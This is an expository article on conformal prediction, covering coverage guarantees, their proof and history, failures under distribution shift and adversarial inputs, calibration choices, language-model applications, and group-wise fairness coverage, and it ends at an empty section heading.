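# Conformal prediction: coverage guarantees under distribution shift, adversarial inputs and fairness constraints

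## What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for expressing how uncertain a prediction is, and it works with any trained model. It returns a *prediction set* instead of a single answer. The set consists of candidate labels in a classification task, or an interval of values when the quantity is numerical. The user chooses an error rate α, and the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, so α = 0.1 gives a 90% target. The method has been applied to image recognition and elections. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, mention that the Washington Post used it in 2020 to estimate how many Democratic and Republican votes were still outstanding in the US presidential election.

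The guarantee is a theorem with a short proof. It holds on one condition, roughly that new cases come from the same source as the examples used to set up the method. Much of the research concerns what happens when that condition fails because the population has changed or someone is manipulating the inputs. It also concerns how useful a guarantee that holds on average is to a group with below-average coverage.

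### Why a model's own confidence is not enough

Most classifiers already output numbers that look like probabilities. A neural network typically ends in a softmax, a formula that turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that predictions with a softmax output of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. Researchers measure the mismatch between confidence and accuracy with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin, and average the gaps.

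Earlier work found that neural networks were overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the opposite in newer image classifiers, which were right more often than their confidence implied. One of these, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of images correctly on the ImageNet benchmark, compared with 81.8% for an older Vision Transformer. But ConvNeXt's confidence was less reliable, with a calibration error of 0.094 compared with 0.038 for the older model.

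Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a model's confidences, divides the raw outputs by one fitted constant. It cut ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016 on familiar data. But on artificially corrupted images, it made the confidences of another recent model, EVA, worse by 0.018 at the fourth of five severity levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. So the direction of the error depends on the model, and how much temperature scaling helps depends on how far the data have shifted, with no guaranteed bound on either.

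### From scores to a set

Conformal prediction checks a model's confidence against data not used to train it. The commonly used version, *split conformal prediction*, starts from a *nonconformity score*, a number that measures how badly a candidate label fits an input according to the model. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the softmax probability of the label. For a numerical prediction, it can be the distance between the predicted value and the candidate value. The choice of score affects how useful the prediction sets are, but not whether the guarantee holds.

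Next comes the *calibration set*, n labelled examples that played no part in training. Training examples would not do, because a model usually fits them more closely than it fits new cases, and their scores would be misleadingly low. The user computes the score of each calibration example at its true label, sorts the n scores, and takes as the *threshold* the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

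where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the prediction set consists of every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose there are nine calibration images, with scores 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.16, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.72, and the target is 90%. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.72, and the prediction set includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.28. If the model assigns a new photograph 0.52 for fox squirrel, 0.33 for marmot, 0.09 for beaver and the rest for other animals, the set contains fox squirrel and marmot. A clearer photograph would probably give a single label, and with this score a very murky one can give an empty set.

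What the method promises is *marginal coverage*:

P(true label is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − α.

"Marginal" means that the probability is an average over both the possible calibration examples and the new inputs. It does not apply to a particular photograph or a particular threshold. A given threshold may cover somewhat more or less than 90% of future cases, depending on which calibration examples were drawn and how many.

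### The rank argument

The proof assumes that the n calibration examples and the new example are together *exchangeable*, meaning that every reordering of the sequence has the same joint distribution. Informally, the order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, although these are not independent.

Because the model was complete before calibration began, the score is a fixed function, and applying a fixed function to exchangeable points gives exchangeable scores. Assuming no ties for now, all (n + 1)! orderings of the n calibration scores and the new input's score at its true label are equally likely. The new score holds any given position in n! of these orderings, so its rank takes each whole number from 1 to n + 1 with probability n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1). It is therefore among the k lowest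 scores with probability k/(n + 1).

Sorting the n calibration scores is enough, even though the full list can't be sorted because the new input's true label is unknown. If the new score is above the threshold, which is the k-th lowest calibration score, then at least k scores lie below it and its rank among all n + 1 scores is at least k + 1. Otherwise, at most k − 1 scores lie below it and its rank is at most k. The true label therefore enters the prediction set exactly when the new score is among the k lowest of all n + 1, so coverage equals k/(n + 1).

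Rounding up makes k at least (n + 1)(1 − α) and less than one more than that. Dividing by n + 1 gives both bounds:

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

In the example with nine scores, the true label's score is equally likely to have any of ten ranks, and the set excludes the label only if its score ranks highest, so coverage is exactly 90%. With ten calibration scores, k is 10 and coverage is 10/11, or about 90.9%. Using the ninth score as the threshold might seem sufficient because 90% of the calibration scores are at or below it, but coverage would be only 9/11, or about 82%. This is why the formula uses n + 1. With eight scores, k would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite and the set includes every label. At n = 500, the upper bound on coverage is 90.2%.

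Ties between scores weaken only the upper bound on coverage, so the sets may cover more often than the user asked but not less often. Breaking ties at random keeps the rank uniform, and a tie at the threshold can only add labels to the set. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) proves that the excess coverage is at most the size of the largest block of tied scores divided by n + 1. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) instead adds to the upper bound the probability that the new score equals any calibration score.

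### What the proof does and does not require

The argument does not depend on the accuracy of the model or the shape of the data distribution. It also holds at every sample size, whereas many statistical guarantees hold only in the limit of large samples. A bad model makes the sets larger. In the extreme case that Angelopoulos and Bates describe, the scores are pure noise, and each set is a random sample of the labels, large enough to contain the true one at the promised rate. Such sets are useless even though they meet the guarantee, so coverage figures should always come with set sizes.

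*MUSE* (2026) presents a neural network for millimetre-wave sensing and communication whose classifiers were overconfident on all four datasets before calibration. Conformal sets with a 90% target contained the true label 89% of the time and held 1.24 labels on average. The shortfall of one percentage point does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees average coverage over many calibration draws, not coverage in a single experiment. However, the 89% figure alone is not enough to tell whether the shortfall came from an unlucky draw or a mild failure of exchangeability.

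The proof's only essential assumption is exchangeability, which is somewhat weaker than the usual machine learning assumption that data points are independent and identically distributed (IID). The two assumptions differ for finite data but nearly coincide for infinite sequences, since a theorem of Bruno de Finetti shows that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of IID ones. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (Vovk, 2025) reviews a result by Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Alexander Gammerman that a method exploiting the IID assumption would not do much better, because one can convert any predictor with valid confidence under that assumption into a conformal predictor without losing much efficiency.

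### Origins

The history of conformal prediction begins with Vladimir Vovk's work in Moscow in the 1980s on the difference between independence and exchangeability in finite data. Vovk was a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, who held that infinite sequences were irrelevant to the link between probability theory and reality. About ten years later, Vovk met Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik. Vapnik's support-vector machine separates two classes by a boundary that depends on a small share of the training examples, called the support vectors.

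Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik turned this property into a measure of confidence in *Learning by Transduction* (1998). Their procedure gives the new example each of the two possible labels in turn and finds the support vectors each time. By symmetry, the new example is no more likely than any other to be a support vector. Suppose that when the new example is labelled "7", it is a support vector and only 5% of the examples are. Then "7" could be correct only if a coincidence with a probability of 5% had occurred, so the procedure can predict "2" with 95% confidence. They tested it on handwritten 2s and 7s from US postal data, with 800 training and 100 test examples. It made five errors and left one case undecided, while the ordinary support-vector machine made one error. They therefore kept the ordinary machine's predictions and used the new procedure only to attach confidences to them.

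The output was still one label and a number. The early method used what statisticians now call e-values: non-negative quantities that average at most one when the assumption holds, so a large value is evidence against it. By 1999 Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders had moved to p-values. In conformal prediction, the p-value of a candidate label is the share of the n + 1 scores, including its own, that are at least as high as its own. The label stays in the set if this share exceeds α. With the nine scores above, a label scoring 0.60 has a p-value of 2/10 and stays, while one scoring 0.91 has a p-value of 1/10 and is excluded. This is a type of rank test, which statisticians had used since the 1940s, and *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) traces conformal prediction and rank tests to the same consequence of exchangeability. Vovk (2020), in *Cross-conformal e-prediction*,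 gives two reasons for the move to p-values. Prediction sets have a guarantee that is very easy to state, and when labels arrive one after another, a slightly randomized version errs independently from one case to the next, so a low error probability leads to a low error frequency.

The original procedure, now known as full conformal prediction, refits the model for every candidate label of every new input, which is rarely practical for a large network. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version, which fits the model only once but withholds the calibration examples from training. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003 while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), the first book on the subject, with Vovk and Gammerman. Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues later brought the method to a wide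 audience in American statistics, and in 2018 Lei's group proved the upper bound for scores without ties.

### Where the guarantee breaks, and where it hides a failure

In his letters to Jacob Bernoulli, Leibniz objected to assuming a stable source of data, arguing that causes change over time and probabilities change with them. Such a change is now called *distribution shift*, and the literature distinguishes several forms.

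*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation from input to label stays the same. Suppose a hospital calibrates a diagnostic model on patients of whom 80% are routine cases and 20% are complicated ones, and the threshold covers 95% of the routine cases and 70% of the complicated ones. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, the guaranteed level. A second hospital uses the same model and threshold, but 60% of its patients are complicated cases. Coverage there falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%, even though the relation from input to label is the same at both hospitals. A new patient's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. It tends to rank high, because complicated cases have high scores and the calibration set had too few of them. A shift toward routine cases would raise coverage, but the prediction sets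 would be larger than they need to be.

*Label shift* is a change in how common each class is, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, an epidemic makes one disease more common without changing its symptoms. If coverage is lower for that disease than for others, average coverage drops because more patients now have it.

The relation between input and label may also change, as when doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that reweighting the calibration scores restores the guarantee under a broad class of shifts if one knows the ratio of each example's likelihood after the shift to its likelihood before. They think this ratio can be obtained in practice mainly under covariate shift, where it depends only on the input, or label shift, where it depends only on the label.

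An *adversarial perturbation* is a deliberate change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model err. It breaks exchangeability because the attacker changes the new input but not the calibration examples. The model may remain confident when it errs. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), a thesis, describes perturbations that sharply reduced accuracy while softmax outputs stayed high. In the example with nine scores, an attack that raises a wrong label's probability to 0.95 leaves at most 0.05 for the true label. The true label's score is then at least 0.95, above the threshold of 0.72, so the prediction set contains only the wrong label.

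A *protected group* is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which law or policy forbids discrimination. Even when exchangeability holds, the overall guarantee can hide poor coverage for such a group. In the first hospital, coverage was 90% with no distribution shift, but only 70% for complicated cases. If those patients came mostly from one ethnic group, that group would bear most of the errors. This is a realistic risk with the simple softmax score, which, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often.

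Uneven coverage and covariate shift are closely related. If the threshold had covered 90% of each type of patient, no change in the mix of patients could have lowered the average coverage. More generally, Angelopoulos and colleagues state that if coverage holds at every possible input, it also holds under every covariate shift. For continuous inputs, however, no method can guarantee coverage at every input with informative prediction sets without further assumptions about the data, so anyone who issues a guarantee has to decide which groups and shifts it should cover.

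## Calibrating a model and stating the guarantee

Anyone issuing a guarantee needs one that holds for the whole population before choosing groups or shifts. Computing it takes a few lines of code. Most of the judgement goes into deciding how many examples to hold out, which score to use and how to word the result.

### Holding out data and testing the result

The user first divides the labelled data into a training set, a calibration set and a test set. Calibration examples cannot be used for training, and no ratio suits all cases. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, points out that complex models may need a larger share of the data for training. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration examples enough for most purposes.

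The user should choose a score before computing it on the calibration set. If someone tries twenty scores on that set and keeps the one that gives the smallest prediction sets, the choice favours scores that happen to suit those examples. A new example is then no longer exchangeable with them, and coverage can fall below the target. Any tuning, including temperature scaling, should use the training data or a separate tuning set. The user then computes the threshold and prediction sets as in the nine-image example.

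Testing has two purposes, which need different data. To find errors in the code, Angelopoulos and Bates pool the calibration and test examples, split them at random at least 100 times, recalibrate each time and average the coverage. This takes little computation because the model doesn't change, so the scores can be reused. The average should be very close to 90%, but it doesn't show whether the threshold actually used came from a lucky or an unlucky draw. Checking that requires test examples that weren't used to set the threshold. If the prediction sets miss the true label for 110 of 1,000 such examples, an exact binomial bound puts the threshold's true error rate below 12.8% with 95% confidence.

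### What each score does to the sets

According to Angelopoulos and Bates, using one minus the softmax probability as the score gives the smallest sets on average, but it can leave hard inputs with an empty set. At the earlier threshold of 0.72, a blurred photograph gets an empty set if the classifier gives ten animals a probability of about 0.1 each.

Adaptive prediction sets (APS) score a candidate label by adding up the model's probabilities from the most probable label down to the candidate. In the earlier photograph, with 0.52 for fox squirrel, 0.33 for marmot and 0.09 for beaver, the APS scores are 0.52, 0.85 and 0.94. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, including labels until the sum reached 90% would give at least 90% coverage for every input. They are not exactly right, so calibration replaces the 90% with a threshold learned from the data. If that threshold is 0.95,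 the blurred photograph gets a set of nine animals. In the original version of APS, the candidate's own probability is multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 before it is added, which keeps coverage from overshooting the target.

APS sets can become very large when there are hundreds of classes, because many tiny and unreliable probabilities have to add up before the sum reaches the threshold. Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty for low-ranked labels:

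RAPS score = APS score + λ · max(0, rank − k_reg),

where the user chooses the size of the penalty, λ, and the rank k_reg after which it starts. With λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2, the fifth animal in the blurred photograph scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the sixth scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. At a threshold of 0.95 the set shrinks from nine animals to five. The actual saving is smaller, because the penalty also raises some calibration scores and with them the threshold. A heavy penalty makes all sets nearly the same size, and the hard inputs whose true label ranks low pay for it in coverage.

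Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, reviews these scores and notes that the developers of RAPS reported much smaller prediction sets than with APS. A later variant, SAPS, keeps only the highest probability and the candidate's rank, on the grounds that the other probabilities are mostly noise. Its developers reported a slight further reduction in set size.

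For numerical predictions, the distance between the predicted and the candidate value gives every interval the same width, however hard the input. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) starts from a model that estimates two quantiles for each input, such as the values that the true answer falls below 5% and 95% of the time. Training for the upper quantile makes an estimate that is too low cost 19 times as much per unit as one that is too high. The score is

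s(x, y) = max(lower(x) − y, y − upper(x)),

which is negative when y lies between the two quantiles. The interval runs from lower(x) − q to upper(x) + q, where q is the threshold. Suppose a model estimates quantiles of $200,000 and $260,000 for an ordinary house and $150,000 and $400,000 for an unusual one. With q = $8,000, the intervals are $192,000 to $268,000 and $142,000 to $408,000. A negative q narrows intervals that were too wide.

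The statistician John Cherian points out in his essay *On conformal prediction* that calibration adjusts every interval by the same amount. The wider interval for the unusual house therefore comes entirely from the quantile model, and if that model is wrong about which houses are hard to price, q will not correct the mistake. Some models output an estimated standard deviation instead. Dividing the error by that estimate also gives intervals of varying width, but Angelopoulos and Bates prefer quantile regression because a standard deviation may have no fixed relation to the quantiles.

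Every score reaches the target coverage if the code is correct, so coverage can't be used to choose between them. Boman therefore compares average set sizes, averaged again over all error rates from near zero up to the model's own. For a network that classifies 76% of ImageNet images correctly, the range stops at 24%, because above that its single best guess would be good enough. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the smallest average is not necessarily best, because a good method gives small sets for easy inputs and large ones for hard inputs. To check a method, they group test cases by set size and find the lowest coverage in any group. Suppose 60% of the sets contain a single label and are right 85% of the time, while the larger sets include the right label 97.5% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 97.5% = 90%, but the single-label sets, which a reader may trust most, are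 wrong 15% of the time.

### How much coverage varies between calibration sets

The coverage of a single threshold varies around the 90% average, and its distribution is known exactly if the examples are independent draws and the scores have no ties.

Let F(t) be the share of future cases whose true label scores at most t, which is the coverage of a threshold t. Applying F to the calibration scores turns them into n independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, so its coverage is the k-th lowest of these draws, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. The mean is k/(n + 1), as in the rank argument. With nine scores and a 90% target, the threshold is the highest score, and coverage falls below 80% exactly when all nine draws do, which has probability 0.8⁹, or about 13%. Hulsman proves that ties can only shift the distribution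 toward higher coverage.

For α = 0.1, the formula gives these figures:

| Calibration examples | Distribution of coverage | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 50 | Beta(46, 5) | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | Beta(181, 20) | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
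| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) observed this spread in a real task in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. They trained a classifier to recognize nine types of tissue in microscope images of the colon, then calibrated it many times on small samples. With ten calibration images, coverage fell below 85% for 19% of the samples, almost exactly as the Beta distribution predicts. They object that the averaged guarantee fits a hospital that recalibrates on fresh data before each round of patients, whereas real hospitals calibrate once or rarely.

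Small calibration sets also occur within large datasets. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of engineers who need a separate error estimate for each region of an aircraft, even though costly simulations have sampled some regions only sparsely.

### A threshold that holds with high confidence

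The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets, but a higher threshold can make it very likely to hold for the particular set used. The idea goes back to the "tolerance limits" of Samuel Wilks and Abraham Wald in the 1940s, and *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) applied it to split conformal prediction.

Suppose the threshold leaves j calibration scores above it. Its coverage is below 1 − α only if no more than j of the n calibration scores came from the highest-scoring fraction α of the population. The chance of such an unrepresentative sample is at most

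P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ j).

The user picks an acceptable risk δ and takes the largest j for which this probability is no greater than δ. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the ordinary threshold is the 901st score, which leaves 99 scores above it, and the formula gives a 48% chance that coverage is below 90%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the user needs j = 84, so the threshold becomes the 916th score. Average coverage rises to 91.5%, and the sets are slightly larger. With 100 examples, the threshold moves from the 91st score to the 96th and average coverage rises to 95%, so the sets grow much more. With fewer than 29 examples, even using the highest score as the threshold doesn't reduce the chance to 5%.

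Vovk also gives a simpler rule, which is to calibrate at the stricter error rate α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). This rule is more conservative than necessary. With 1,000 examples it uses the 940th score instead of the 916th, and with fewer than 150 it gives no usable error rate. Since a computer can find the exact binomial answer immediately, there is little reason to use the approximation.

A user who keeps the ordinary threshold can report that, with 95% confidence, it covers at least 88.4% of future cases if n = 1,000, or at least about 85% if n = 100. Kladny and colleagues consider guarantees of this type useful only for very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic when a thousand labelled examples are available, but many medical projects have fewer.

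This protection depends on splitting the data. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, prove that full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate answer, cannot offer it without further assumptions. They construct a fitting algorithm for which about 10% of training sets give almost no coverage and the rest give almost complete coverage, so the average is still 90%. The algorithm is artificial, and at α = 0.1 their bound is uninformative below about 38,000 training examples. But coverage also varied widely in their experiments when small changes to the data greatly changed the fitted model. CV+, a compromise between splitting the data and full conformal prediction, fits several models, each without one part of the data. It has a high-confidence guarantee, but only for an error rate of about 2α.

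### Losses other than a missed label

For some tasks, "the set contains the true label" is the wrong measure of success. A program that outlines tumours on scans will nearly always miss a few pixels, and what matters is how many. *Conformal risk control* extends the method to any loss that has a known maximum B and never increases as the output becomes more cautious. Let λ measure caution, so that a larger λ marks more pixels as possible tumour, and let R(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration examples. The user takes the smallest λ for which

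(n · R(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. The term B replaces the new example's unknown loss with the maximum possible loss. If the unknown loss were known, one could choose the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples was at most α. By exchangeability, the new example's expected loss at that λ would be at most α. Using B instead cannot make the chosen λ smaller, and a larger λ cannot increase the loss.

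With 99 scans, a loss equal to the missed fraction of the tumour and α = 0.1, the formula requires an average calibration loss of at most 9/99, or 9.1%. If the loss is 1 for a missed label and 0 otherwise, the condition reduces to the usual threshold, as Hulsman shows. The guarantee again concerns an average, so a program that finds 90% of every tumour satisfies it, and so does one that outlines nine tumours perfectly and misses the tenth. If the second pattern is unacceptable, the user needs a different loss, such as 1 whenever the program misses more than a fifth of the tumour.

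Hulsman describes two related methods. Upper-confidence-bound calibration limits the loss with high confidence for the calibration set at hand, like the binomial threshold above. "Learn then test" treats each setting as a hypothesis to test, so it also works for losses that can both rise and fall as λ changes.

### Answers from language models

Answering a multiple-choice question is ordinary classification. Open-ended text has too many possible answers to score them all, so researchers calibrate how much to delete from one answer or how many answers to collect.

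In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced a method that deletes low-confidence claims from an answer. It splits the answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence, such as the share of repeated answers that agree with it. For calibration, people mark the claims in n answers as true or false. An answer's score is the highest confidence of any false claim in it, or zero if there are none, and the threshold is the k-th lowest score, as before. From a new answer, the method deletes every claim with confidence at or below the threshold. The remaining claims are all true exactly when the new answer's score is no higher than the threshold, which has probability at least 1 − α by the rank argument.

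Suppose an answer makes four claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and only the claim at 0.80 is false. A threshold of 0.85 removes it, along with the true claim at 0.60. If more than a tenth of the calibration answers contain a false claim with very high confidence, a 90% target leaves almost nothing of any answer. Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès addressed this by letting the guaranteed level vary with the question, so a hard question can get a fuller answer with a weaker guarantee. They also tuned the confidence score to keep more claims. In 2025 Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues adapted deletion to step-by-step reasoning, where a conclusion is little use without the steps that support it.

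The system Victor Quach and colleagues introduced in 2023 instead samples answers until a calibrated stopping rule is satisfied, and it guarantees with a chosen probability that at least one answer in the collection is acceptable. This requires the model to produce an acceptable answer within the sampling limit often enough. If it fails to do so on 15% of questions, no stopping rule can reach 90% coverage.

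Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies published between 2023 and early 2026 in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* and compared the performance of 30 methods. Methods that used only the generated text tended to come closer to the target coverage, with smaller prediction sets, than methods with access to the model's raw outputs, possibly because the models' word-by-word probabilities are unreliable. The reviewers had expected the opposite. The result is good news for users of commercial models, which often don't expose those probabilities.

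With claim deletion, a 90% guarantee means at most one answer in ten, on average, still contains a claim the annotators would have marked as false. The guarantee applies only to questions from the same source as the calibration questions. It does not identify which answers are faulty, and an answer with every claim deleted counts as a success.

### The objection to averaged guarantees

The computer scientist Ben Recht has argued that such guarantees are often of little use to decision-makers. Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) sets out his argument and replies to it. Recht's main complaint is that a doctor wants to know how reliable the set is for a particular patient, while the guarantee averages over patients and calibration sets. Acting on a prediction may also change the population and so break exchangeability. Where people can correct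 a bad decision later, Recht thinks this ability matters more than accurate prediction sets.

Cherian accepts much of the objection about calibration sets. With 100 examples and a 90% target, naively choosing the 90th score gives average coverage of 89.1%, while the conformal method chooses the 91st and gives 90.1%. This one-point correction is small compared with the standard deviation between calibration sets, which is three points, and it shrinks faster than the standard deviation as the calibration set grows. Cherian thinks the real value of split conformal prediction comes from using a good score and testing on data that the model has not seen. A larger calibration set or the binomial threshold deals with this part of the objection.

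Neither helps with the average over patients. Hullman accepts that limitation but argues that the value of a prediction set depends on how it is used and what the alternatives are. For a doctor diagnosing a skin condition, the alternative may be the model's single best guess, or a fixed-length list with unchecked softmax probabilities. A set whose size varies at least indicates which cases are harder, and it may bring to mind a diagnosis a hurried doctor would have missed. It may also distract the doctor with irrelevant diagnoses. On correcting mistakes later, one reader replied that the treatments left after a wrong diagnosis are usually worse than those available at the start.

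Another reader described a preregistered randomized trial in which people completed tasks more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. Because both groups had the guarantee, the trial supports using sets that adapt to the difficulty of the case, but it does not show that the guarantee itself improved decisions. It therefore does not undermine Recht's central point that the 90% is a property of the procedure over many cases, not the probability that one particular set is right.

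### What an honest statement contains

That misreading is common. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), also by Hullman, puts it first in a list of misconceptions found in medical papers. To prevent it, whoever issues a guarantee should state what the percentage averages over, and whether it holds on average over calibration sets or with a stated confidence for the one in use. Readers also need to know where and when the calibration data were collected, how many examples there were and what counted as a correct answer. The statement should give set sizes and the coverage of single-label sets, measured on data that had no part in calibration. For a skin-diagnosis tool with a threshold at the 916th of 1,000 scores, it might read:

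> The developer calibrated this tool on 1,000 photographs, chosen at random from those taken at two clinics between January and June, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. With 95% confidence, its sets of possible diagnoses will contain the confirmed one for at least 90% of future photographs from these clinics, as long as the patient population, cameras and diagnostic criteria stay the same. On 1,000 further photographs, the sets contained 1.8 diagnoses on average, and most contained three or fewer. They missed the correct diagnosis 83 times. Of the 600 sets with a single diagnosis, 13% were wrong. The 90% figure is not the probability that the set for a particular patient is correct.

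## Choosing for whom the coverage must hold

The skin-diagnosis tool's 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all photographs from two clinics. A patient with dark skin might ask whether it also holds for dark skin, and a doctor whether it holds for melanoma. A guarantee for each individual photograph isn't achievable, but a developer who uses more calibration data can guarantee coverage for a limited list of groups.

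### Why coverage at every input is out of reach

Coverage at every input would mean that, whatever the data distribution,

P(true label is in the prediction set | input is x) ≥ 1 − α

for almost every x. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that only useless methods achieve this when inputs are continuous. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate the theorem for numerical predictions. Any method with this property produces intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, except at inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

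The proof compares two populations that are almost impossible to distinguish from a finite sample. Take a patient with input x and pick any value y. Let the second population match the real one except in a tiny region around x, where the true answer is always y. If the region is small enough, a sample of n patients will almost certainly include nobody from it, so the data look the same in both populations and the method returns the same interval at x. In the second population, the guarantee requires this interval to contain y with probability at least 1 − α. The interval must therefore contain y just as often in the real population. Since y could have been any number, every number belongs to the interval with probability at least 1 − α, so the expected length is infinite.

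In classification, the same argument shows that every label must appear in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α. With 50 possible diagnoses and a 90% target, the average set would contain at least 45. A tool that ignored the patient's data could achieve the same coverage with an average of 45 by listing all 50 diagnoses 90% of the time and none otherwise.

A natural compromise is to demand coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to raise the overall coverage to 1 − αδ. For example, 99% overall coverage ensures 90% coverage in every group of at least a tenth of the patients, because a group of that size with more than 10% errors would by itself push the overall error rate above 1%. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can produce shorter intervals than this one. If prediction errors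 follow a normal curve, the 99% intervals are 57% wider than 90% intervals.

The compromise fails because "every group" includes groups chosen to contain the method's failures. If the prediction sets miss the true answer for 2% of patients, those patients and another 8% form a group in which a fifth of the sets are wrong. Nobody could name such a group in advance, but with continuous inputs no two patients are exactly alike, so a finite sample can't rule out that some rule based on the inputs picks out exactly these patients.

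Improving on the crude solution requires restricting the groups. Barber and colleagues measure the complexity of a collection of groups by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For groups of the form "everyone within some distance of a given patient", the dimension is the number of input variables plus one. When the dimension is well below δn/log²n, where n is the number of examples, they can construct intervals close to the best of their type. When it is 2n + 2 or more, no method can beat the crude solution. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so if the groups are neighbourhoods defined on raw pixels, improving on the crude solution takes at least about 75,000 examples.

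Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, restrict the guarantee in another way, by smoothing the error rate over similar inputs and bounding the root mean square of this local error rate. Ordinary conformal prediction bounds only the mean. If the root mean square is at most 10%, at most one patient in nine can have a local error rate above 30%, compared with one in three under an ordinary 90% guarantee.

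### One threshold per group or class

The simplest achievable guarantee covers a fixed list of non-overlapping groups. The developer sorts the calibration examples by group and uses the usual rule to compute a threshold for each group. Each new case gets its own group's threshold. The rank argument applies within each group, so coverage is at least 1 − α in every group. Vovk and colleagues named this *Mondrian conformal prediction*, after the painter's rectangular grids. In the earlier hospital example, complicated cases would get a higher threshold and larger sets, and routine cases a lower threshold and smaller sets.

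Romano, Barber, Sabatti and Candès (2020) proposed *equalized coverage*, a fairness standard that requires the same coverage level for every protected group. Setting a separate threshold for each group achieves this, although a group's coverage may exceed the target by up to 1/(n + 1) if it has n calibration examples and no tied scores. The prediction sets may still differ in size between groups. Zhou and Sesia (2024), in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, regard this as useful information, because users can tell from larger sets that the model is less reliable for a group. The larger sets may also put that group at a disadvantage.

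Each group needs its own calibration set. A 90% target requires at least nine examples per group for a finite threshold, and many more for stable coverage. Combining attributes quickly reduces the number of examples per group. Zhou and Sesia tested methods on nursery school applications with five potentially sensitive attributes, which have 3, 4, 2, 3 and 3 possible values and so define 216 groups. Even the largest calibration set, with 2,500 applications, averaged fewer than 12 per group. Using a separate threshold for each combination produced very large prediction sets at all but the largest sample sizes.

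A group can also consist of all cases with the same true label. The program compares each candidate label's score with the threshold for that label, so it includes "melanoma" if melanoma's score is no higher than the melanoma threshold. This works without knowing the true class, and coverage is at least 1 − α for every class. This *class-conditional* calibration needs a lot of data when there are many classes. At a 90% target, each class needs at least 9 calibration images for its threshold to be finite, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes require at least 9,000. Using 100 images per class would require 100,000.

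Tiffany Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a version of class-conditional conformal prediction in 2023 that needs less calibration data. They use part of the data to group classes with similar score distributions into clusters, then use the rest to set one threshold per cluster. The coverage guarantee then applies to each cluster. Coverage for an individual class can fall below the target by at most the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in its cluster.

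### How far a group can fall under a shared threshold

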